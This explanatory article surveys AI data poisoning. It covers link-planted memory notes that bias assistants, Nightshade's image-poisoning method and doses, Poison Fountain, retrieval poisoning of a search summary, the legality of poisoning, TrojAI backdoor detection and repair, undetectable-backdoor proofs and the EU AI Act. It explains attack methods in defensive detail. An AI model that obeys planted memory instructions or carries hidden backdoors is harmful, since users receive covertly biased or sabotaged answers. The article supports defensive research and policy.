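Copilot and most other assistants let users view and delete saved notes. This helps people who suspect a problem, but Microsoft says users may not realise anything is wrong or know how to check. A note that calls a website a good source on invoicing also looks like something the user might have said.

Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each note came from, so that the assistant can give less weight to notes from untrusted sources. They found no robust way to do this in current systems. For the buttons, the record would have to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in. Otherwise the assistant would record the user as the source of the company's advertisement.

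The assistant could also ask the user before saving. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS catalogue, lists outside validation of memory updates among the recommended defences. A message saying that a link from a certain website would save that site as a trusted source would tell the user what they need to know. Asking about every note would be tiresome, so the assistant could ask only about notes that come from a link, which would rarely interrupt anyone. A provider could go further and block such notes altogether. Users would lose little, because they can always type the request themselves.

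Automatic defences have a mixed record. Dash and colleagues tested four tools for detecting prompt injections, and the best caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary information. Pulipaka and colleagues added optimised warnings to the assistant's own instructions. This cut the rate at which GPT-5.5 saved false notes from 99.8% to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to the defence raised the rate to 15% on GPT-5.5 and 65% on Kimi. These warnings concern outside documents, so they may do nothing about a request that appears to come from the user.

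Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had the agent give each new record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected every record, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with perfect trust scores, and 54 of them were poisoned.

### Harm that an outside audit can't see

Researchers studied the Pravda network by putting the same questions to public chatbots. That method fails here because an auditor who opens a new account gets an assistant with an empty memory. The auditor could click the buttons and test the effect, but this would show only what might have happened to other people. The effect on each person would depend on which assistant they used, when they clicked and what else was in its memory.

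The attempts are much easier to audit than the harm. The full request is in the link, so anyone can scan websites for buttons that mention memory, as Microsoft and Reflectiz did using different methods. Only the AI provider could find out how many notes were saved as a result. It could search for thousands of users who apparently trust the same obscure company, though that would mean searching through private notes. A less intrusive option is to count how often a link leads to a saved note and publish the totals by website.

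Consumer-protection law could cover an attempt to bias an assistant without proof that its answers were biased. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against practices likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A button labelled "Summarize" that also prompts the assistant to give lasting favourable treatment seems a good candidate for such action. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from hiding the commercial purpose of what they do if hiding it is likely to affect a consumer's decisions.

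A company could reply that the user clicked willingly and could have read the request. That defence is stronger if the assistant waits for the user to press enter than if it sends the request at once. It would be much stronger if the button said "Summarize this and remember us as a source". Reflectiz similarly regards a flattering ready-made question as ordinary marketing, but an instruction to save something without the user's knowledge as poisoning.

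Advertising rules that require labels are harder to apply. The company could label the button, but the recommendation comes weeks later from an assistant that nobody has paid and that may have no record that the note began as marketing. Many of the buyers are businesses, but the EU directive protects only consumers, so the finance chief in Microsoft's example would have to rely on separate rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

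Neither Microsoft nor Reflectiz mentions any action by a regulator. That is only weak evidence that none has acted, because both were writing for security teams. Microsoft didn't name the 31 companies, so an authority that wanted to pursue them would first have to find the buttons itself. It could then order a company to remove its button, but it would need the AI providers' help to delete the notes.

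## Poisoning as protest: Nightshade and Poison Fountain

Some people poison AI systems openly and claim a right to do it. Many of them are artists, whose pictures developers copy from the web to train image generators, usually without asking. A site owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong thing. Ben Zhao, one of its makers, told Communications of the ACM that he sees it as an aggressive form of copyright protection that would make unlicensed training too risky.

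### How a picture of a dog teaches "cat"

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, adapted the feature-collision method to models that generate pictures from text. Suppose an artist wants to spoil the word "dog". The program starts with a captioned photograph of a dog and asks an open image model for "a photo of a cat". It then changes the dog photograph slightly, over 500 steps, until its internal features nearly match those of the generated cat. With $x$ for the dog photograph, $\delta$ for the change, $x^a$ for the generated cat and $F$ for the part of the model that extracts features, the program looks for

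$$\min_{\delta} \; \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x^a) \rVert^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(v(\delta) - p,\ 0\big)$$

The first term gets smaller as the dog's features approach the cat's. In the second, $v(\delta)$ estimates how visible the change is to a person, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit $p$. The altered picture still looks like a dog and matches its caption. A model that trains on enough of these pictures draws cats when a user asks for dogs.

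The program uses generated images of cats because real photographs of cats differ so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out. The generated images all show typical cats, so they push the model in the same direction.

### How many pictures it takes

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million pictures and continued training three existing open models on 100,000 new pictures. For a reliable attack, they needed up to 1,000 ordinary pictures with wrong captions per concept, but about 100 with Nightshade.

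The table shows the percentage of images from Stable Diffusion XL, one of the existing models, that a classifier judged not to match the prompt. For clean models, this was below 8%. "Distance" measures how far apart the model places two words in meaning.

| Concept in the prompt | Concepts in this group, on average | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned concept | 1 | 85 | 96 | 97 |
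| Distance up to 3 | 5 | 76 | 94 | 96 |
| Distance 3 to 6 | 13 | 69 | 79 | 88 |
| Distance 6 to 9 | 52 | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| Distance over 9 | 1,929 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Users therefore can't get around the poison by asking for a "puppy" or a "husky". Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled the images produced when users requested a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, even when the request did not mention fantasy.

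The figure of 100 applies to an existing model that gets a fairly small update containing the poison. A model trained from scratch on a much larger collection would be harder to poison. When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of them. As with a common word in the spam filter, the poison has to outweigh a lot of clean evidence. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures, about 282,000 relate to "fantasy". If the same ratio held there, the attack would take about 5,600 poisoned pictures. A few hundred artists working together could produce that many, but one artist probably couldn't.

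The researchers also poisoned 250 concepts at once, after which Stable Diffusion XL drew bad pictures even for prompts unrelated to any of them. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6. Random noise scores 49.4. But the attack used 100 poisoned pictures per concept, or 25,000 in total, which was a fifth of everything in the update.

### LightShed and the missing evidence

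Shan and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out the poison, but none removed enough of it. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) had much more success with *LightShed*. Anyone can download Nightshade, so the researchers could make as many poisoned pictures as they liked and train a detector on them. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. LightShed then estimates what Nightshade added to a picture and removes it.

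Shan and colleagues point out that a developer who detects and discards Nightshade pictures is doing what the artist wanted. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can put pressure on technology companies, similarly describes poisoning as becoming a "data strike", in which people withhold their data, once it is detected. Removing the poison from a picture is worse for artists, because the developer can then train on it. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the aim was to let artists know they are still at risk and to work with them on better protection.

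An artist also can't update a picture that someone has already copied. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), a Polish essay that doubts the value of these tools as resistance, makes a related point about Glaze, an earlier Chicago program that hides an artist's style from imitators. The artist must choose one protection, while the imitator can keep trying ways around it, and sometimes resizing the picture is enough.

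Artists have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. This figure doesn't measure how many altered pictures they posted or how many ended up in a training set. Nightshade has worked in laboratory tests, but the researchers put the poisoned images into the training data themselves. There is no public evidence that it has changed a commercial model, but a developer would have little reason to announce such damage, so it may have gone unreported.

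### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, aims to damage AI in general. It gives website owners links to hide in their pages. A crawler that follows them finds what the project calls a "practically endless stream of poisoned training data", mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies to a single unnamed source who spoke to The Register, a technology news site.

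Nobody has reported how many sites use the links or whether any model has learned from the code. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* says that the project was inspired by research in which small amounts of poison were enough to affect a model. The best-known example, the 250-document study, tested a backdoor with a made-up trigger. Poison Fountain is meant to cause general damage, which Halder and colleagues found depends on the poisoned share of the data. The web already contains a lot of buggy code, so the project would presumably have to produce an enormous amount to make a noticeable difference. Developers can also test code by running it, which they can't do with a false opinion.

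### A president with rabies

A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI also started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the group's members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7 after the vice president had bitten him. For a time, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead got an AI summary stating that he was.

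This was very probably retrieval poisoning. The false answer was temporary, which fits a system that looked up the posts and later stopped finding or using them. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who got a similar result by publishing a made-up ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, too soon for training to be the cause. Despite the post's title, neither case shows that anyone changed a trained model.

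Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. A person who reads that the vice president was 205 years old will understand the joke, but the summary left out the age.

### Self-defence

The case for Nightshade starts from the weakness of the alternatives. Yacura (2024), in *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, notes that OpenAI's opt-out form covered only future datasets, so pictures already in a dataset would presumably stay there. The courts have not been a reliable remedy either. In Britain, the picture agency Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an illegal copy of its photographs. The court disagreed because the model's parameters did not store or reproduce the pictures, according to the law firm RWK Goodman (2025). Thomson, an Australian communication researcher, suggests seeing poisoning as an innovative response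 to a violation of artists' moral rights.

Nightshade also differs from most weapons in that it harms only developers who take the picture. A company that respects the artist's instructions avoids the poison as long as the picture stays on the artist's site. But pictures rarely stay there, because fans repost them on sites with no such instructions, where a crawler that obeys every rule can pick them up.

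An artist who poisons pictures on their own site still can't aim the poison at one company. Many developers use the same public collections, so a picture meant for a large company may end up in a university's model. The large company can probably also afford better filters than the university. Once a model has learned from the poison, its users get a cat when they ask for a dog, even though they had no part in taking the artist's picture.

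These objections are more serious for Poison Fountain. An artist's complaint would end if developers asked permission and paid, but Poison Fountain opposes the technology itself. Someone can accept self-defence as a justification for Nightshade without accepting it for a campaign that would continue after every artist had been paid.

### Civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University in Australia defend a broader range of poisoning in Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026). They compare it to earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls, and cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought breaking the law could help stabilise a just constitution. They argue that poisoning may be justified, even where it is illegal, if governments let AI companies violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work.

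Rawls's theory fits poisoning badly, however. He had in mind people who break the law in public and accept the legal consequences, so that the majority can see they are sincere. Nightshade's makers published their work under their own names, but the poison works best if nobody notices it, and Poison Fountain's supposed insiders are anonymous. *Data Leverage* also points out that poisoning involves deception and has to affect a system's other users to hurt the company.

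The Monash researchers accept that this is a significant problem. People trust AI systems too much, so a damaged model may keep misleading them instead of driving them away. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, likewise warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. Protesters also can't be sure what form the damage will take. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving unsafe answers to questions unrelated to code. Faulty code scattered through a web crawl may not have the same effect as this concentrated fine-tuning, but a protester trying to make a model useless could conceivably make it dangerous.

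### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has two relevant parts. One forbids obtaining information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorization. An artist who posts a poisoned picture obtains nothing from the developer's computer. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) suggested that poisoning might still violate this part if courts treated a breach of a website's terms as exceeding authorization. The Supreme Court's narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) has since made this unlikely.

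The other part is a bigger risk for poisoners. It forbids knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, a program or a system. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning probably violates this part on its face. But their analysis assumed a user who feeds bad data into a service, as people did with Microsoft's Tay, whereas an artist puts a picture on a website and the developer's crawler takes it.

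A court would have to decide whether answering a crawler's request counts as transmitting. Both sides could cite precedents. Courts have applied this part of the Act to mass emails that overwhelmed a company's systems, even though a company invites messages by having an email address. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), which the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) discusses, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program spread through a network and caused damage with no further direction from him. But that program entered other people's computers by itself, whereas a poisoned picture stays where it is until someone copies it.

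It is also hard to say when a model is damaged. An earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), said that an attack like the warfarin one "could plausibly" violate the Act, but found the question less clear for systems with an open-ended purpose. A developer can compare a dosing model's output with the right answer, but would find it harder to prove that one more strange picture impaired a model that imitates whatever is on the web.

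A court may distinguish the two projects by intent. A prosecutor could quote the stated aim on Poison Fountain's website, which is to inflict damage. An artist could say that the purpose was to keep a picture out of a training set. That defence is stronger for a Glaze user than for a Nightshade user, because Nightshade's makers describe it as a way to corrupt a model for all its users.

Showing that the crawler had ignored robots.txt probably wouldn't help the artist much. According to the law firm Proskauer, a federal appeals court held in a case involving the company hiQ that the Act's ban on access "without authorization" does not apply to public websites. An artist in that court's territory therefore couldn't easily claim to be stopping a hacker. The developer might still have infringed copyright or broken a contract, two of the claims listed in Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age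 of AI* (2026), but the Act has no exception for people who damage a computer in response. Bick (2024) calls poisoning a "novel legal self-help technique". *Taking Intellectual Property into Their Own Hands* (Adler and Fromer, 2019) describes much milder self-help, mostly shaming copiers on social media and sometimes copying the copy.

### Computer-misuse law in Britain

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to do an act in relation to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised, with the intention of impairing a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness about such harm is also enough, which makes the offence broader in this respect than the American one. The offence does not require actual impairment, so a prosecutor could in principle charge someone behind Poison Fountain without finding a model that had learned from its code.

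The difficulty would be proving that the person knew the act was unauthorised. A developer who sends out a crawler seems to consent to whatever a website serves, but that consent may have limits. In 2006, an English court held that a company which accepts email has not consented to a flood of messages sent to disrupt its systems. A judge could reason the same way about pages written only to damage a model, but an artist who altered a picture on a personal website could sincerely believe that no permission was needed. RWK Goodman also lists the Computer Misuse Act among the laws that might apply to scraping itself, so the artist and the developer could each accuse the other of breaking it.

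No prosecution or lawsuit over poisoned data served to a crawler appears to have been reported in Britain or the United States. Penningtons Manches Cooper's advice to British companies covers contracts, audits and supplier checks, but not action against whoever planted the poisoned data. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize a different problem, the use of AI to damage computers.

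AI companies have their own reasons to avoid a test case. To win damages, a company would have to show that the defendant's material made its model worse, which would mean letting the defendant's lawyers examine its training data. If the defendant were an artist, the company would also have to explain in court why it had copied the picture after being told not to.

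## Testing a model for hidden backdoors: the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence community, investigated how much the buyer of a finished model can learn about backdoors from the model alone. A company that suspects poisoning can search its own training data, but a buyer such as a defence ministry usually can't, because the supplier keeps the data. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor either.

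IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* (2024), the programme aimed to find backdoors in a completed AI system before anyone deployed it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation the programme was meant to address, in which an agency outsources the development of a model and its procurement staff then have to decide whether to trust what they receive.

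### How the test rounds worked

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and put backdoors in about half of them. In each round, research teams received some of these models, labelled clean or backdoored, and used them to develop a detector. NIST then ran the detectors on models the teams had not seen, on machines without internet access, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Later rounds had fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

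The backdoors also became harder to find. The early triggers were coloured shapes on pictures of traffic signs. Some changed the label of only one kind of sign, or worked only in one position or colour. Other triggers were colour filters that altered the whole picture.

Some rounds were closer to military uses. In one, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wandered around it. When those objects took up flanking or tailing positions, a backdoored vehicle headed for the obstacle instead. An attacker could set off such a backdoor by moving around the vehicle in the right pattern, without touching its sensors or software. Other rounds covered models that detect malware in documents or hostile traffic on a network.

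### Reconstructing the trigger

The tests a buyer can run depend on what the supplier provides. Li and colleagues' survey groups defences by the stage at which they are used. Defences used before training require access to the data, those used during training require control of the process, and those used on a finished model usually require its parameters and a few clean examples. TrojAI concentrated on finished models.

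Its most successful approach was to work backwards to the trigger. The classic version is *Neural Cleanse* (2019), whose authors include Shawn Shan and Ben Zhao, later two of the makers of Nightshade. For each label $t$ that an image model can give, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. With $f$ for the model, $x$ for a clean picture, $p$ for the patch's colours and $m$ for a mask that marks which pixels it covers, it searches for

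$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x} L\big(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term is small when the patched pictures get label $t$, and the second penalises large patches. Suppose that making the model label any traffic sign "stop" takes a patch covering a fifth of the picture, and most other labels need about as much, but "speed limit" takes only a few pixels. The tester would suspect a backdoor that leads to "speed limit".

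The tester needs the model's parameters and some clean pictures, but not the training data. The method can miss a trigger that is a colour filter, because the filter isn't a small patch. It can also miss a trigger that works on only one kind of sign, unless the tester searches every pair of original and target labels separately. With 100 labels, that means 9,900 searches.

The search takes even longer for models that locate several objects in one picture. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising locations early and considering only polygon-shaped patches.

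False alarms are harder to eliminate, because clean models also have weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may take grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that association much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural Trojans". In object detection, some patches fooled clean models more than half the time.

A buyer can show the supplier a reconstructed trigger, though people may not recognise it. In a 2024 competition, 100 survey participants tried to identify software-reconstructed triggers by choosing from eight options. With one TrojAI team's tool, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 3% recognised an apple.

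### Comparing parameters

Other teams trained a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by their parameters. This is quick and doesn't require running the suspect model. But it requires a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored, and it doesn't identify a trigger that would support a positive result.

The comparison is also difficult because neurons have no fixed order. Two networks can behave identically with their neurons in different places, so the tenth parameter in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. Sorting the parameters by size before comparing them helped in some cases, raising the detection score from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that recognize handwritten digits.

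That score is the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best AUC for trigger reconstruction in selected rounds and, where Reese and colleagues report it, the best AUC for one method of comparing parameters.

| Round | Task | Models in the hidden test set | Trigger reconstruction | Parameter comparison |
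|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Classifying the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 185 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| February 2024 | Detecting hostile network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | – |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | – |

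Detecting backdoors by comparing models' parameters was nearly perfect in one round but little better than guessing five months later, when the models had more varied designs and training data. Even among image classifiers, a detector that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another. A ministry therefore can't assume that a detector's published score applies to the model it wants to buy.

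### Scanning language models

The perfect score for large language models is misleading. In that round, each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and the models had learned the phrases so thoroughly that their output revealed them. Given the word "mercury", for example, a model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

The winning detector, BAIT, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It gives the model ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer. If one of these tokens leads to the same sentence with near certainty, whatever the prompt, that sentence is probably the planted response. In a larger test on 125 models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work.

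Less reliable backdoors were much harder to find. The models in the April round had backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators gave the four leading detectors models with lower success rates, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. These weaker backdoors matter because an attacker may need only one success, as with Hu and colleagues' command-line agent. Detection suffered less in an older round with smaller question-answering models, where weaker backdoors typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05.

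In October 2024, the evaluators introduced a backdoor with no fixed response. When the trigger appeared, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, in different words each time. BAIT searches for one repeated sentence, so it seems poorly suited to this backdoor. Reese and colleagues give no score for the round in their summary of trigger-reconstruction results.

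Microsoft researchers published a different scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the scanner uses this to search for the trigger. It prompts a model with the formatting markers that normally open a chat, which can make the model reproduce some of those examples. It then breaks the output into short pieces and adds each piece to ordinary prompts. A piece is suspicious if it makes the model's answers much less varied, or if the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

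The tester doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything, but does need the model's parameters, so the scanner can't test a model that the supplier offers only as an online service. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response. It would presumably work poorly against an attack like the one by Bouaziz and colleagues, where the trigger never appears in the training text, so the model has no copy of it to reproduce.

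*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors could persist through standard safety training, and later researchers looked for signs of them in a model's internal activity. On 40 TrojAI language models, a simple test of this activity detected when a backdoor was active with an average AUC of 0.998 when the planted response came right after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. But the researchers built the test from examples containing the trigger, which a buyer wouldn't have.

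### When the buyer can see the training data

A ministry with enough bargaining power could demand the training data too. One way to search it is the spectral-signature method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018. The tester runs every training example with a given label through the trained model and records its internal features $h_i$. Most of these examples resemble one another, but backdoored ones also carry the trigger, so their features tend to differ from the average in the same direction. The tester finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most and scores each example by its distance from the average $\mu$ along that direction:

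$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The tester removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again. On the road signs in *BadNets*, this might separate stop signs with a sticker and the label "speed limit" from real speed-limit signs. The method fails if ordinary differences, such as those between day and night photographs, produce more variation than the poison does. It works even less well on pretraining text, which has no labels to sort it by and in which a few hundred poisoned documents could go unnoticed among billions.

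A dishonest supplier could also hand over a clean dataset that it never used to train the model. The ministry could check by retraining the model on that data, but this may produce different parameters even if the supplier was honest, and few buyers could afford to retrain a large language model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

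Their first construction uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component to the model that checks whether an input contains a valid signature and changes the answer if it does. The trainer holds the key, and can make tiny changes to any input so that it carries a signature. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor without the key is as hard as forging a signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers has no practical chance of finding one, though someone who examined the model's structure might notice the added component.

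The second construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to certain simple models whose training begins by drawing random numbers. The malicious trainer draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and a tester could distinguish it from the usual distribution only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof doesn't cover the large networks behind modern chatbots, but nobody has proved that those networks are safe from a similar attack.

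Both constructions require control of training. Someone who only plants text on the web can't choose the developer's random numbers or add a component to the model. The model has to learn the backdoor from examples during the developer's ordinary training, and this may leave traces, such as the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner looks for. The theorem therefore leaves open whether poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor. It applies most directly to a ministry that distrusts its supplier, because the supplier controls training.

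### Removing a backdoor

A buyer might try to repair every model without first finding out whether it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues credit work by Goldwasser and others with evidence that this could be practical, and TrojAI held separate repair rounds in its final year. The evaluators scored each repair by how far it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) and how much of the model's accuracy it preserved:

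$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

For a clean model, the first factor counts as 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score.

On image models, one method scored 0.97. It corrected the model's internal signals as each picture came in, without changing the parameters. It had learned to do this from 288 other models, half of them backdoored. Pruning parameters, a simpler method, scored 0.52 and damaged the clean models so badly that they then classified only 51% of ordinary pictures correctly.

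The best score on language models was also 0.52, not much higher than the 0.45 scored by NIST's own example submission, which teams could use as a template. In the best team's repaired models, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another team got this down to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

One method from the programme, Selective Amnesia, trains a model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again. This suits a classifier that can relearn its task from a small dataset, but a language model that forgot everything would have to be pretrained again.

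Machine unlearning aims to remove only the influence of particular training examples. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, define success by comparison with a model that never saw those examples. Training involves chance, so the comparison is between probabilities. Let $P_U(B)$ be the probability that unlearning produces a model in some set $B$, and $P_R(B)$ the probability that retraining without the examples does. For every possible $B$, unlearning must satisfy

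$$P_U(B) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_R(B) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P_R(B) \le e^{\varepsilon} P_U(B) + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Developers can achieve this by deleting the examples and retraining the model from scratch. Approximate methods need less computation. One adjusts the parameters to increase the model's error on the unwanted examples, but too many steps damage everything else the model has learned. For large models, researchers can't measure the two probabilities directly, so they rely on indirect tests.

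Either way, someone has to identify the poisoned examples first. In the research on mislabelled data that Marino and colleagues review, some studies found that removing only part of the bad data helps, while others suggest it can backfire. A buyer who has neither the data nor the trigger can't use this kind of unlearning.

### A thousand models and a vote

A developer can limit in advance how much damage a given number of poisoned examples can do. Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed dividing the training data into many separate shares, training one model on each, and having the models vote on every answer. A fixed rule assigns each example to a share based only on that example's content. One added example can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

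Suppose there are 1,000 models, and 700 of them label a picture "tank" while 300 label it "truck". If the attacker's examples switch $r$ votes from "tank" to "truck", the result is $700 - r$ to $300 + r$. "Tank" stays ahead as long as

$$700 - r > 300 + r, \quad \text{or} \quad r < 200$$

Adding fewer than 200 examples therefore can't change the answer, however the attacker designs them. Adding 200 could force a tie, but only if each one switched a vote. Altering an existing example can count as two changes, because it removes the original from one share and may add the new version to another.

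Unlike a detector's score, this guarantee is a proof, and it doesn't depend on the type of trigger. But it covers one answer at a time, and an answer that won by 510 votes to 490 would be safe against only nine added examples. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on handwritten digits, at least half of the test pictures were safe against more than 500 added examples. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, at least half were safe against nine.

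The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data. The developer of a large language model would have to train 1,000 models on a thousandth of the text each, and all of them would be much less capable than one model trained on everything. Every question would then need 1,000 answers. Votes are also hard to count when the answers are paragraphs, because two models can give the same advice in different words. And a ministry can't rely on the guarantee unless it can check that the supplier kept the shares separate.

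### What a certificate can record

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or a certification body to examine models before they go into critical systems. They also conclude that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed, and they call large language models an unsolved security challenge. Reese, the programme's manager, was more optimistic in an earlier IARPA article, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, where he said the work was proving that "this is not an unsolvable problem".

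A certificate from such a body could show which tests a model had passed, but not that the model had no backdoor. Suppose that 1% of the models on offer have backdoors, and a test catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 8,920 would pass, including 10 with backdoors, so a certificate would reduce the buyer's risk from 1% to about 0.1%. But if half of the attackers used a kind of backdoor that the test always missed, 55 backdoored models would pass, and a model with the same certificate would carry a risk of about 0.6%.

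The same test would flag 1,080 models, 990 of them clean. A ministry that rejected all of these would mostly be punishing honest suppliers, who would have no way to prove that their models were clean. The real share of backdoored models is unknown. Researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks, but detectors with these weaknesses could have missed some.

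A certification body that publishes its detectors helps attackers, just as a developer does by publishing its data filters. If it keeps the detectors secret, a rejected supplier can't check the result. TrojAI published sample models and scores but withheld the models used for the final tests. This made it harder for teams to tailor their detectors to the test, but attackers can still practise against the published methods.

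A certificate would be useful in procurement only if it identified the exact model file and listed the kinds of trigger the testers looked for, the access they had and the error rates of their detectors on similar models. It would expire with the next update, since retraining could introduce a new backdoor. A contract could therefore give the ministry access to the parameters and a right to test every new version. Many suppliers would resist sharing their parameters, especially with a foreign government, and a ministry that accepted only an online service could not run most of the tests described here.

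Reese and colleagues advise against relying on any single safeguard and also recommend monitoring models in use. A check on the model's outputs, like the medical knowledge-graph filter, can catch some bad answers even when nobody knows the trigger. For a system that identifies ships, a ministry could also run models side by side, as Abtahi and colleagues suggest for hospitals, and require a matching result from a second supplier's model before anyone acts. That would cost more and slow decisions down.

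## The European Union's legal duty to guard against data poisoning

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require suppliers of some AI systems to guard against data poisoning, a protection that buyers usually have to negotiate for. The requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### What the Act requires

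The Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it or uses it under its own name. Deployers have lighter duties. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit. The second covers AI in products that must already meet EU safety law, such as medical devices.

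Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve certain attacks. The list of attacks, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes manipulation of the training data (data poisoning) and of pre-trained components (model poisoning). A provider that builds on a downloaded model therefore can't ignore the risk that the model contains a backdoor.

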